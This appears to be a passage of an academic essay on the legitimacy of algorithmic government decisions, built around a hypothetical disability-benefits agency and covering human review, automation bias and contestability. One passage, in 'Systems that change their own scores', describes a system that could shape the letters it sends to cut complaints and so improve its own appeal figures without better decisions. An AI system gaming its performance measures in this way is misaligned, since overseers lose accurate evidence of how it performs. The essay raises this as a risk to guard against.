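An agency that uses a statistical system may be unable to give a claimant the kind of reason the law requires. Suppose it refused her disability benefits because people with similar prescriptions and work histories rarely qualified. That is a fact about other people, but her legal eligibility depends on what she can do. If the agency instead told her, "The assessor saw you walk 200 metres without stopping," that would be a reason about her, and she could reply that she spent the next day in bed. Officials also judge people by type, but often by familiar stereotypes that a lawyer would recognise. Software can sort people by combinations of facts that nobody has a name for, which makes unfair treatment harder to notice.

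### Expertise and the right to rule

Estlund has a more general argument against giving power to whoever knows most. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, reconstructs the reasoning that Estlund opposes, which leads to rule by experts, or epistocracy:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on reaching them.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are.
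3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority is in the hands of an expert elite.

Estlund can accept that experts exist, but he objects to the third step because an expert may be correct without being entitled to rule. Authority needs a justification that the people under it could accept, and they may reasonably decline to accept that one group is wise enough to rule them. Even the best disability doctor in the country can award benefits only if Parliament gives her that power. Similarly, an error rate of 3% may be a good reason for Parliament to authorise the agency's system, but the system still needs that authorisation.

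Danaher extends the argument to what he calls algocracy, government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithmic systems threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. He calls this problem opacity, though he worries mainly about incomprehensibility.

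Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf space is free. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no worker could find anything without the software's directions. Danaher thinks that knowing the general purpose is not enough when a public body uses coercion. If the tax authority says only that its system picks out likely evaders, citizens cannot question the factors it used to pick them.

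He considers two responses to the threat and finds neither satisfactory. One is resistance, which means dismantling the systems. That would give up benefits such as catching tax evaders whom an understaffed revenue office would miss. It might also leave minorities less protected from officials' unconscious bias.

The other response is accommodation, which means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to stay involved. Danaher examines four proposals:

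| Proposal | Why Danaher doubts it |
| --- | --- |
| Human review of the software's decisions | Reviewers may be unable to follow them, or may depend on a small group of experts who can |
| Drugs or implants that improve human thinking | Modest improvements would not bring complex systems within reach, and they may not arrive in time |
| Citizens recording what officials do | Recordings supply data without explaining how the software used it |
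| Giving each citizen an AI partner | Someone else has to build it, and its user may simply defer to it |

He accepts that review combined with better human thinking might work if the law limited governments to systems that human experts could understand, and if enough people could reach that level of expertise.

Danaher is too quick to treat reliance on experts as a return to epistocracy. Estlund objects to experts who rule. A statistician who explains the agency's software to a tribunal has knowledge but no power to decide the case. She would rule in practice only if the tribunal could do nothing but repeat her opinion, and the tribunal can reduce that danger by hearing another statistician who works for the claimant. Danaher is right that the danger grows as the software becomes harder to explain. But tax law already fails his standard, which is that citizens would ideally understand such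 decisions without expert help.

### The rights and duties behind the objection to opacity

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that Danaher oversimplifies how opacity makes government illegitimate. Volkov argues that opacity does so only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or breaches of duties owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these duties in the relevant sense, so standards designed for human government do not apply to them with quite the same force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithms is illegitimate would therefore need a new argument.

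The claim about breaches helps distinguish between uses of the same software. The agency could use an incomprehensible model to predict how many staff it would need on Monday without denying any claimant something she was owed. But if it used the model to refuse claims, it might breach its duty to apply the statute or a claimant's right to answer the evidence against her.

The other half of Volkov's reply has less force against an agency, which must answer for its decisions whatever software it buys. The reply would matter more if an algorithm governed with no agency or minister answerable for it. People would then have to say what was wrong with the arrangement without accusing the algorithm of failing in its duties.

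### Raz's case for obeying a better decider

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered the best case for obeying a more capable decider. On his service conception of authority, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. An arbitrator, for example, should base her ruling on the reasons that already apply to the two sides. She normally has authority over them if they would act on those reasons better by following her ruling than by working out the answer themselves. The ruling then replaces their own weighing of those reasons, because if they treated it as just one more consideration, they would still have to work out the answer themselves.

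This gives officials at the benefits agency a strong reason to defer to the system. An official already has reason to pay the people who qualify and refuse those who do not, and following the system cuts his errors from 8% of cases to 3%. If he follows it only when he agrees with it, he will make the same decisions he would have made alone, and his error rate will go back to 8%. He can do better than the system only by overriding it when he has a particular reason to think it is wrong, such as a hospital letter it never received.

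The claimant has less reason to accept her refusal. The system may serve the official's reasons, and the public's reasons for wanting the law applied, without serving hers. If she is one of the 1,800 people it wrongly refuses, accepting its decision leaves her without money she is entitled to.

On Raz's account, authority also varies by subject and by person. A leading pharmacologist may have no reason to defer to the government about the safety of a drug. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's claims each year involve a rare illness, and the system gets 300 of them wrong. Officials, at their usual error rate, would get 160 wrong. The system's overall error rate would still be 3%, but officials would have no reason to defer to it about that illness.

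Raz added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Many people think this about whom to marry, and citizens of a democracy might think it about how generous disability benefits should be. He also held that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, since otherwise they could not rely on its guidance. This resembles Lazar's publicity requirement, but reliable evidence that a system makes good decisions might satisfy Raz's requirement even if nobody could explain how the system reached them.

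Some errors are obvious even to people who could not have produced the right answer. Raz's example is a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, you can see that the total is wrong without adding anything up. A refusal letter that describes a woman's prostate trouble contains the same kind of error. On Raz's view, a tribunal could set such decisions aside without claiming to be a better judge of disability than the system.

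Estlund's objection still applies to Raz. A brilliant financial adviser may give you every reason to follow her advice, but she has no right to move your money without your permission. Raz explains why people should often listen to a better decider, but he is less convincing about why the decider may force them to comply.

### Whether a track record can replace understanding

People accept medicines that work for reasons nobody knows, and most would prefer one to a worse drug that doctors could explain. Lazar takes this objection to his view seriously, but replies that the medical case has features that government often lacks: researchers can measure the results in controlled trials, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same outcome. The agency has at most some of these features. Claimants may suspect, perhaps correctly, that it wants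 to save money.

It can at least try to measure its errors. Suppose a panel of doctors re-examines 1,000 of the system's decisions, chosen at random from both awards and refusals. If the panel never makes a mistake, it should find about 30 errors, and chance would rarely push the number outside 20 to 40. Officials would have made about 80 errors, so the audit would clearly show which does better overall. It would show very little about the rare illness, because only about 20 cases would involve it, and the system would get perhaps three of them wrong where officials would have got one or two wrong.

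The doctors will make mistakes too. If they are wrong in 5% of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they will disagree with about 77 of its 1,000 decisions, and the doctors will be wrong in most of those disagreements. They would disagree with about 122 of the officials' decisions, so the audit would still show that the system is more accurate, but nobody could tell its true error rate from the result. If the doctors learned the work alongside the officials and make the same mistakes, the audit will understate the officials' error rate.

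A track record can therefore replace much understanding when the task is narrow, the cases are numerous and someone can check a fair sample. It is a much poorer guide to new conditions. If the developer updates the software or a new illness appears, the agency's results come from conditions that no longer exist, and someone who understood how the system worked could better judge whether to expect trouble. Even an excellent record cannot settle how to weigh wrong refusals against wrong awards, or Lazar's questions about whether the agency followed a proper procedure and had the right to decide.

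### Systems that change their own scores

A track record is even weaker evidence if the system affects the figures that people use to judge it. In Lazar's example from the criminal courts, a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a tool predicts that he will be rearrested, so nobody can learn what he would have done if released.

Something similar could happen to disability claimants. Suppose the agency counts a refusal as correct if the claimant has a job within a year. Of the 1,800 people it wrongly refuses, 600 take jobs that damage their health because they can't otherwise pay the rent. The agency now records 2,400 errors instead of 3,000. If the developer trains the next version on these records, the software will learn to classify people like those 600 as fit for work.

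The agency could also judge itself by the number of successful appeals. Assuming the tribunal never errs, claimants currently overturn 900 of its 30,000 refusals, or 3%. If the agency introduces a longer form and half of these claimants give up, the figure may fall to 1.5% even though its decisions are no better. This could happen without anyone intending it if a system adjusts the agency's letters to reduce complaints, since long, discouraging letters might do that well.

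The standard itself may drift over a longer period. Doctors who train on the system's past decisions may come to share its idea of what counts as disabled, and a panel of these doctors would then find few errors. Public satisfaction is not a safe measure either, because people's beliefs can be shaped. Lazar counts this as a form of power and cites research in which language models with built-in opinions shifted their users' views. If voters learn how well the agency is doing from a chatbot it supplies, the agency is partly responsible for their approval.

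The agency can protect some of its evidence. It can fix its measures before it installs the software, and it can ask doctors to examine a random sample of claimants without seeing the software's output. With Parliament's permission, it could also pay a few hundred randomly chosen people whom the software would have refused, and compare their work and health with those of similar people who were refused. This would cost money but leave none of those paid worse off, and it would show how far refusals were causing the outcomes that seemed to confirm them. Someone outside the agency must enforce these precautions, because an agency that wants its software to score well has little reason to look for evidence that it performs badly.

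### What each tradition would accept from the agency

Lazar's kind of liberal and a republican would agree about the worst arrangements. Neither would accept an accurate system with a secret threshold and no effective appeal. They might disagree about the following:

| Arrangement | Liberal view | Republican view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency explains its fraud checks only to a parliamentary committee | Acceptable if secrecy is necessary and the committee can judge the explanation | Acceptable only if the committee can force changes and claimants have some hold over it |
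| In an emergency, the director can change the threshold under published rules, and Parliament reviews the change a month later | Acceptable if the risk of abuse is low and the director has to explain the change | Doubtful, because claimants depend on the director's goodwill for a month |
| Nobody can explain individual decisions, but a claimants' organisation can halt the system or reopen any case | Doubtful, because the public may be unable to tell whether the system applies the law | More acceptable, if the organisation can recognise bad decisions |

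The second row depends on what each side means by freedom. Lazar wants to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He says republicans want to eliminate even the possibility of interference, which he considers impossible and undesirable. He also thinks they explain less because they combine freedom, equality and self-determination into a single idea. The first criticism applies less to Pettit's version of republicanism, since he treats domination as a matter of degree. A republican could accept the director's emergency power if a court could suspend a change within a day or two.

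If the agency had more money to spend, Lazar's liberal would use it to find out which rules the software actually applies and explain them to the public, while a republican would use it to give claimants a representative whom the agency cannot dismiss and whose objections it cannot ignore. Each would soon need the other's measure as well, because the representative must understand the rules before she can object to them, and an explanation does little for a wrongly refused claimant if nobody can make the agency pay her.

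## Deciding whether a human should have the last word

An obvious way to give claimants some control over the benefits agency's system is to let a person overrule it. Green observed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that governments around the world have made human oversight central to their rules on public-sector algorithms. But a reviewer who can correct the system's mistakes can also overturn its correct decisions, and a more accurate system gives her more of those to overturn.

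### How review can add errors

Suppose officials review all 100,000 of the system's decisions and can change any of them. They correct half of its 3,000 errors, leaving 1,500. They also wrongly overturn 3% of the correct decisions. Because there are 97,000 correct decisions, even this low rate creates 2,910 new errors. The agency ends the year with 4,410 errors, almost 50% more than the system would have made alone.

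Claimants suffer most of the harm. The system awards more claims than it refuses, so the officials have more correct awards than correct refusals to overturn by mistake, and wrong refusals rise from 1,800 to 2,964.

The result changes if the same officials look at fewer cases:

| What officials review | Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
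| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Every decision | 100,000 | 1,500 | 2,910 | 4,410 |
| Every refusal | 30,000 | 900 | 846 | 2,946 |
| Contested refusals only | 3,000 | 450 | 63 | 2,613 |

Whether review reduces errors depends on three rates: the share of reviewed decisions that are wrong (*e*), the share of those errors that reviewers catch (*c*), and the share of correct decisions that they overturn (*w*). On average, reviewers remove *c* × *e* errors per decision and add *w* × (1 − *e*), so review reduces errors only if *w* is below *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*). If the system is wrong in 3% of cases and reviewers catch half of its errors, that threshold is 0.015 / 0.97, or about 1.5%. Reviewers who overturn 3% of correct decisions would then add about twice as many errors as they remove.

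If the system were wrong in 8% of cases, the limit would be about 4.3%, and full review by the same officials would cut its errors from 8,000 to 6,760. Once the system's error rate falls below about 5.7%, full review by these officials adds more errors than it corrects. An agency could therefore introduce full review for good reasons, keep improving its software, and find a few years later that review was increasing errors even though the reviewers were no worse at their jobs.

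Contested refusals are more likely to be wrong than refusals in general, because claimants tend to contest the wrong ones. Three in ten contested refusals are wrong, so officials who catch half of these errors could overturn up to 21% of the correct refusals before review did more harm than good. They might overturn more than 3% of the correct ones, perhaps because they assume that anyone who appeals has a good reason. They might also catch more than half of the errors, because a claimant who appeals can send in evidence that the system didn't have, such as a hospital letter.

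Reviewing every refusal halves wrong refusals from 1,800 to 900 but raises wrong awards from 1,200 to 2,046, so the total number of errors hardly changes. A minister who thinks wrongly refusing a disabled person is much worse than paying someone by mistake could reasonably choose this, if the agency had the staff for 30,000 reviews.

### Experiments with people and better systems

The officials' 50% and 3% are invented, but researchers have run many experiments on how people perform when they can overrule software. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements tested, the person made the final decision after seeing the software's output. The paper uses Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small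 and 0.5 is medium.

People did better with the software than without it (*g* = 0.64), but people and software together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was larger when the software was better (−0.54), while combining them produced a gain when the people were better (0.46).

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with software were less accurate than the software alone on one task and more accurate on another. The software's predictions were right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept every prediction. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

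The agency's officials, whose error rate is 8% compared with the system's 3%, resemble the participants who judged hotel reviews. If they have the last word, the error rate will probably be between those two figures. An agency that compared the reviewed decisions with its officials' earlier record would report an improvement, even though the system would have done better alone.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many of the participants were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025, revised May 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the experiments also gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. In the few studies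 that gave feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback).

Feedback seemed to matter most when the software also explained its outputs. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (−0.31), and explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of about the same size (0.30), though the uncertainty range for that gain includes zero. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none of them randomly assigned who received it, so another difference between the studies could explain the result.

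If they are right, the agency has a problem, because an official who overturns a refusal rarely finds out whether she was right. The agency could have a panel of doctors re-examine some of the cases she has reviewed and tell her the results. That would be slow, but without it she may learn no more about the system's weaknesses in ten years than a volunteer does in an afternoon.

### Trusting the system too little or too much

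People can worsen a good system's results by overruling it too often. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023) in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their answers. Although they earned more for each correct answer, they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. Their accuracy was 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% of people without the system.

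Telling people how accurate the system is may not help much. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues (2019), which Buijsman also reports, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate. The agency should not expect its officials to defer appropriately just because they have read on a training slide that the system is right in 97% of cases.

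Professionals can make the opposite mistake and defer too much to a system. Dell'Acqua (2022) asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with help from AI. According to Buijsman, recruiters whose system was 85% accurate spent less time and effort on the task and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They seem to have stopped thinking for themselves because their system was better.

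Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives a medical example. A 2023 study had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience.

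The EDPS paper also mentions police officers in Durham, England, who frequently followed a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. This is weaker evidence than the mammogram study, which measured what the radiologists did when the AI was wrong. Officers who checked every case carefully would also agree most of the time with a tool that was usually right.

The way a system presents its output may affect how much people rely on it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on assistance that gave them the answer than on assistance that helped them deliberate. When the system later gave bad guidance, people who had come to rely on it missed even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, but it does suggest that an agency should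 test its reviewers after months of routine agreement, when they are likely to be least attentive.

Automation bias also changes the break-even calculation. Reviewers who usually agree with the system will overturn few correct decisions, but they will also catch few errors. If they catch only 10% of errors, full review reduces the total number of errors only if they overturn fewer than about 0.3% of correct decisions. If they simply approve everything, the agency pays for 100,000 reviews and still makes 3,000 errors. It may also mislead claimants by telling them that a person made the decision.

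Some reviewers notice an error and let it stand. The EDPS points out that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves to have been right. An agency that investigates every override and never investigates an approval gives its officials a strong reason to approve. Reviewers may also lack the power to correct the error. When the English exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

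### Whether reviewers make decisions fairer

Some extra errors might be worth accepting if reviewers stopped the system from treating one group worse than others. But reviewers could also introduce unequal treatment themselves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight can introduce inaccuracy and bias. To find out what effect its reviewers have, the agency would have to measure each group's error rate before and after review. Counting total corrections would not be enough, because an official might correct hundreds of errors, but mostly for people whose lives resemble her own.

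Review can still help a group that the system serves badly, such as the 2,000 claimants with a rare illness. If the same officials review all of these claims, they correct 150 of the system's 300 errors and add 51 of their own, leaving 201. But officials deciding alone would make only 160 errors, so the agency should have them decide these claims without the system, at least until the developer improves it.

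Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight handover, where a person takes over when the system reaches the limit of its competence. They distinguish it from detecting errors in the system's output, and from the more demanding aim of having the person and the system together outperform either alone. Handover is the easiest of these for the agency because nobody has to spot individual mistakes, but somebody has to know where the system is weak. EDPS warns against assuming that the system will detect its own weaknesses and pass those cases on. The agency would therefore need to audit claims separately for each illness to find them.

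### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) looks for a principle that would justify such a right in general and doesn't find one. He considers decisions in which the state grants benefits or uses coercion. He points out that people already shape every machine-learning system when they choose its goals and training data, so the right must mean, more specifically, that a person looks at a case after the machine has classified it.

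Huq considers four possible justifications:

- *Accuracy.* On tasks that both can do, machines will often make fewer errors than people.
- *The interests of the person affected.* She may want to take part and give her reasons, but the state often changes people's rights through general rules without hearing each of them.
- *The quality of the decision.* Critics say that machines judge people by statistics about others, but officials do not always have evidence about the individual either.
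- *Effects on society.* Machine decisions may concentrate power in the state and large companies, but scattered individuals with a right of appeal are unlikely to reverse that.

He also found no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning when he wrote. The mammogram study has since weakened that part of his case. But the study hardly helps his opponents, because a right to a human decision is worth less if the human tends to repeat the machine's answer.

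Huq uses two American cases to introduce the question of whether a human should have the last word. Catherine Taylor, in Arkansas, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when a conscientious official looked into it. In Flint, Michigan, a machine-learning tool was very good at finding defective water pipes, but in 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes far less often. The official who rescued Taylor is easier to remember than the Flint households that waited longer for safe pipes, because nobody can name those households.

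Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves much of the detail to later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position more broadly as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines.

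Huq argues for compulsory audits or an ombudsman over individual lawsuits in *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, written for general readers in Psyche. He expects well-off families to appeal more often than poor ones, including when the machine is right. If wealthy parents successfully challenge low grades that their children deserved, appeals will add errors and increase the advantage of the rich.

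This could happen at the benefits agency, depending on who appeals. In the example, 30% of contested refusals are wrong, and review removes 387 errors overall. If confident people with weak claims made most of the appeals, so that only 2% of contested refusals were wrong, the same officials would correct 30 errors and add 88. An agency can estimate this percentage by having doctors re-examine a sample of contested refusals. If it is so low that review adds more errors than it corrects, offering free advice to claimants who rarely appeal would be better than abolishing appeals.

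Another problem with the audits Huq prefers is that they do not identify most of the people the system has wrongly refused, whereas officials who hear appeals would find 450 of them. An audit can show that the system is wrong in 3% of cases, and it may force the developer to correct a fault. But someone who has lost her rent money has a claim to a correct decision now, and better software next year would not satisfy that claim.

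His argument is stronger for systems that are bad to begin with. In 2013, Michigan introduced MiDAS, software for handling unemployment claims. It labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent over about two years, and roughly 85% of those labels were false. When people worked with the software, about 44% of their fraud findings were still false, according to Psyche. Almost any review would improve on a system that inaccurate. Reviewers who caught only half of the false labels and cleared every real fraudster would still have left fewer errors. But a process in which 44% of fraud findings are false should not be running, and a right to have a person check the result does not address that.

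### Doctors who dare not disagree

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) worry in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that the law may take the last word away from people without anyone deciding that it should. They argue that once software is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosing a disease, American malpractice law will treat its use as the standard of care. A hospital that relies on doctors alone will then risk a negligence claim whenever something goes wrong.

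At first, a doctor and a machine may do better together than either alone because they make different kinds of mistake. As the machine improves, the doctor's interventions become more likely to do harm, and she also has a legal reason to stop overriding it. If a patient dies after she overrides the machine, a lawyer can point out that the machine was more likely to be right, whereas she has a good defence if she followed it.

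Fewer wrong diagnoses would be good for patients, but Froomkin and colleagues fear what they call a diagnostic monoculture, in which medicine relies on one mechanised approach. Suppose the software consistently mistakes one disease for another, and every doctor prescribes the treatment that follows from its diagnosis. The records will contain no patients who received the right treatment for those symptoms, so the next version will have no data that could correct the error. Neither the software nor an outside observer would necessarily detect it. The problem would be worse if a second system chose the treatment. Froomkin and colleagues also expect hospitals to need fewer doctors, so over time fewer people would have the skill to notice such errors.

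They therefore propose changing the standard of care to require doctors to participate meaningfully. They accept that this would be expensive, since hospitals would pay for the machine and still employ the doctors. It would also set the interests of the current patient, who wants the most accurate diagnosis, against those of future patients, who benefit if someone sometimes tries something else.

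Berz argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors have a duty to adopt or rely on AI only if their institutions have endorsed it and it is transparent enough for them to make an informed judgement. If so, statistical superiority alone would not create the pressure that Froomkin and colleagues predict from malpractice law. But hospitals may endorse the software to save money, and doctors who worry about being sued may defer to it before any court has settled the question.

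Requiring doctors to take part will not produce independent evidence if they are afraid to disagree, so the law would also have to protect reasonable overrides. Not every case needs a doctor to have the last word. A hospital could ask doctors to diagnose a random sample of patients before seeing the machine's answer, then look closely at the disagreements. Where nobody could otherwise tell which answer was right, consenting patients could join a trial comparing the treatments. This would preserve some variety with far fewer errors than letting every doctor overrule the machine at will.

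The benefits agency has a similar reason to keep some independent human decisions. If officials decided 1,000 randomly chosen claims without the system, they would make about 50 more errors than it would, a modest harm in return for a check on the other 99,000 decisions. The agency could reduce that harm further by letting claimants appeal against decisions made by either officials or the system.

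### What a human decision is worth apart from accuracy

Many people would object to a machine having the last word even if it made no mistakes. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to take into account, and perhaps never will be. A claimant may want to tell her story to someone who knows what pain is like before the state denies her benefits. She may also hope for mercy, which a person can show even when the rules are against her.

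Huq doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. An official may rush through the case, take a dislike to the claimant or make her discuss humiliating details in front of a stranger. Some people would rather give these details to a machine that does not judge them. He also argues that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. He concedes that he cannot refute someone who holds that a legitimate state must involve people personally in decisions about them, though he does not find that view compelling.

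His point about dignity is a good reason to let claimants choose, but a poor reason to deny a human decision to those who want one, since anyone who prefers the machine need not ask for a person. In the example, having a person review contested refusals also reduces errors. Accuracy and human judgement conflict when the agency requires a person to decide every claim, which adds 1,164 wrong refusals a year. The agency would struggle to justify those refusals to the claimants as respect for their dignity.

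A claimant can also be heard without having a person decide the case. An official could listen, add what she learned to the file and leave the decision to the system. This might satisfy a claimant whose main worry was a missing fact, but not one who wanted the official to be able to act on what she had heard. It would be insulting to hold an interview that could never change the outcome.

Another possibility is to use the software earlier in the process. Buijsman thinks we should avoid arrangements in which AI largely replaces the decision-maker and people only check its outputs. At the agency, software could find the relevant pages in a long medical file and leave the official to decide the claim. Solove and Matsumi's observation that people often review algorithmic output badly gives this some support, since an official who makes the decision herself has no output to approve. The agency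 would still have to measure the result. If officials with this help were wrong in 5% of cases, they would make 2,000 more errors a year than the system, and somebody would have to justify those extra errors to the public.

Some questions have no error rate to compare. Suppose a law grants benefits to people who cannot "reasonably" be expected to work. Doctors can establish how much pain a claimant is in, but whether it is reasonable to expect her to work through it is a moral question. Huq excludes machines from such questions, mainly because software that learned to predict from past records could not answer them. That reason is weaker now that language models can produce long arguments about ethics. Estlund's objection to rule by experts is a better reason, because a good argument about what "reasonably" should mean does not give whoever makes it the right to decide. Parliament or a tribunal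 should settle the meaning, and the system can then apply that meaning to the cases it fits.

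## Getting reasons that a person can use to contest a decision

A claimant who is refused a disability benefit has to give whoever has the final say a ground for changing the decision. Suppose the benefits agency tells her, "You would have received the benefit if your doctor had prescribed a stronger painkiller." She could ask her doctor for the stronger drug and apply again, but she still doesn't know whether the agency was right to refuse her.

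### Advice for next time and grounds for objecting now

Such advice is a form of recourse, which assumes that the decision was correct. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) instead assume that the decision may be wrong and ask what evidence should lead the operator to change it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that the operator revoke a decision. They count reviewing the decision, correcting it or rerunning the procedure as revoking it.

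Contestability requires more than information, but the definition shows why contesting a decision is harder than following advice. An operator that gives advice usually has no reason to want it to fail. Someone who contests a decision has to find the mistake herself, and an operator that fears a lawsuit may not want her to find it.

Huang and Grote set aside the question of whether the agency should use the system at all, which they call justification. Experts can judge that question from the system's record over thousands of cases, but a claimant can't tell from a good record whether her own refusal was a mistake.

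They also distinguish two standards for the information she needs. A triggering standard requires only enough to show a serious possibility of error and so start a review, while an overturn standard requires enough to change the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, while Freiesleben and colleagues are mainly interested in what would justify a reversal. An explanation that meets Huang and Grote's standard can therefore be too weak for Freiesleben and colleagues' purposes.

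### When a refusal is wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues define three decisions that can differ. Let *y* be 1 if a claimant really qualifies and 0 if she doesn't. Let *x* be the true facts about her on the points the system considers, and *p*(*x*) the proportion of people with those facts who qualify. The operator sets a threshold, τ. The system makes an estimate, *p̂*, from the facts in its records, *x̃*, which may be wrong.

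- The *normatively correct* decision is to award the benefit if *y* = 1.
- The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the one that the true facts *x* support, is to award it if *p*(*x*) > τ.
- The *actual* decision is to award it if *p̂*(*x̃*) > τ.

Suppose ten claimants have identical and accurate files, three of them qualify, and the threshold for approval is a 50% chance of qualifying. Refusing all ten is the correct decision given the evidence, but it wrongly denies three of them. A bank can accept such mistakes because it never promised to lend to everyone who would repay. A benefits agency can't dismiss them so easily, because the law entitles all three people to the money. To show that they qualify, those three will need evidence from outside their files.

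"Normative" here refers to the operator's own principles, so a person can hold the operator to them. A claimant who thinks the legal test is unfair needs a different argument.

Freiesleben and colleagues also define two weaker findings. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the system decides wrongly in at least one case close to the claimant's. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong in at least one such case. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so neither finding is enough to overturn her refusal.

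### Five kinds of reason for one refusal

Take a claimant whose illness flares up, and suppose the law grants the benefit to people who cannot walk 50 metres on most days. She can't, so she qualifies. But the agency's records still list a weekly exercise class that she gave up eight months ago. The system estimates her chance of qualifying at 44% and refuses her. The agency could give her any of these reasons:

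| Kind of reason | What the agency tells her |
| --- | --- |
| The rule applied | "You qualify only if you cannot walk 50 metres on most days." |
| The data used | "Our records show that you go to an exercise class every week." |
| The factors that weighed most | "The exercise class counted most against you." |
| A counterfactual explanation | "If you had not gone to the class, we would have awarded the benefit." |
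| The system's own account | "Your prescriptions suggest that your condition is well controlled." |

**The rule** lets her or an adviser check whether the agency is using the right legal test. If the agency admitted to counting how far people can walk on their best day, she could challenge that for everyone with a fluctuating illness. In her case the rule is correct, but it doesn't explain why the agency thinks she can walk further than she can. The agency could also quote the statute accurately while its software estimates something else.

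**The data** would show her the mistake at once. Huang and Grote give a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records show too high a debt-to-income ratio. The figure might be out of date, or a clerk might have mistyped it. They think the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is right, because an explanation of the model would reveal an error only if it included that ratio.

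Freiesleben and colleagues would also let people run the model on corrected facts, which they call what-if access. If the disability claimant removes the exercise class and the estimate rises to 58%, the refusal is wrong by the agency's own standard. This assumes that the model handles the corrected facts properly, but the agency can hardly deny that while relying on the same model for everyone else. A list of data helps less when something is missing. If the agency never received a letter from her hospital, she has to notice that it isn't on the list.

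**The factors that weighed most** usually come from a separate technique such as LIME. It makes many slightly altered versions of her file, records how the system's estimate changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows which facts pushed the estimate up or down in cases like hers. If she learned that the exercise class counted most, she would know to check that record first.

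The formula may also reveal a factor that works in an odd direction, such as hospital visits that make a disability award less likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if the formula fits closely enough, a real conflict of this kind shows that the model is inaccurate somewhere nearby, but not that the decision was wrong. In one of their constructed examples, a person's true chance is 60% and the model's estimate is 80%. The estimates fall as people's true chances rise, yet with a threshold of 50% the model decides correctly for this person and everyone close to her. They find a similar limit in Anchors, a technique that looks for a set of facts sufficient to keep the output the same in nearby cases.

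**A counterfactual explanation** describes what would have had to be different about a person's case for the decision to change. Freiesleben and colleagues generated some from a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. The model refused one applicant who asked for 1,344, but would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 38 more. They had let the model overfit, and it was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone in the data would be right 70% of the time. The example therefore shows the kind of decision a counterfactual can reveal, but it is little evidence of how often real lenders make such decisions.

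Even this absurdity doesn't prove that the bank should have lent the money. Two nearly identical applicants should usually get the same answer, but the correct answer might be to refuse both, in which case the mistake would be to approve the larger request.

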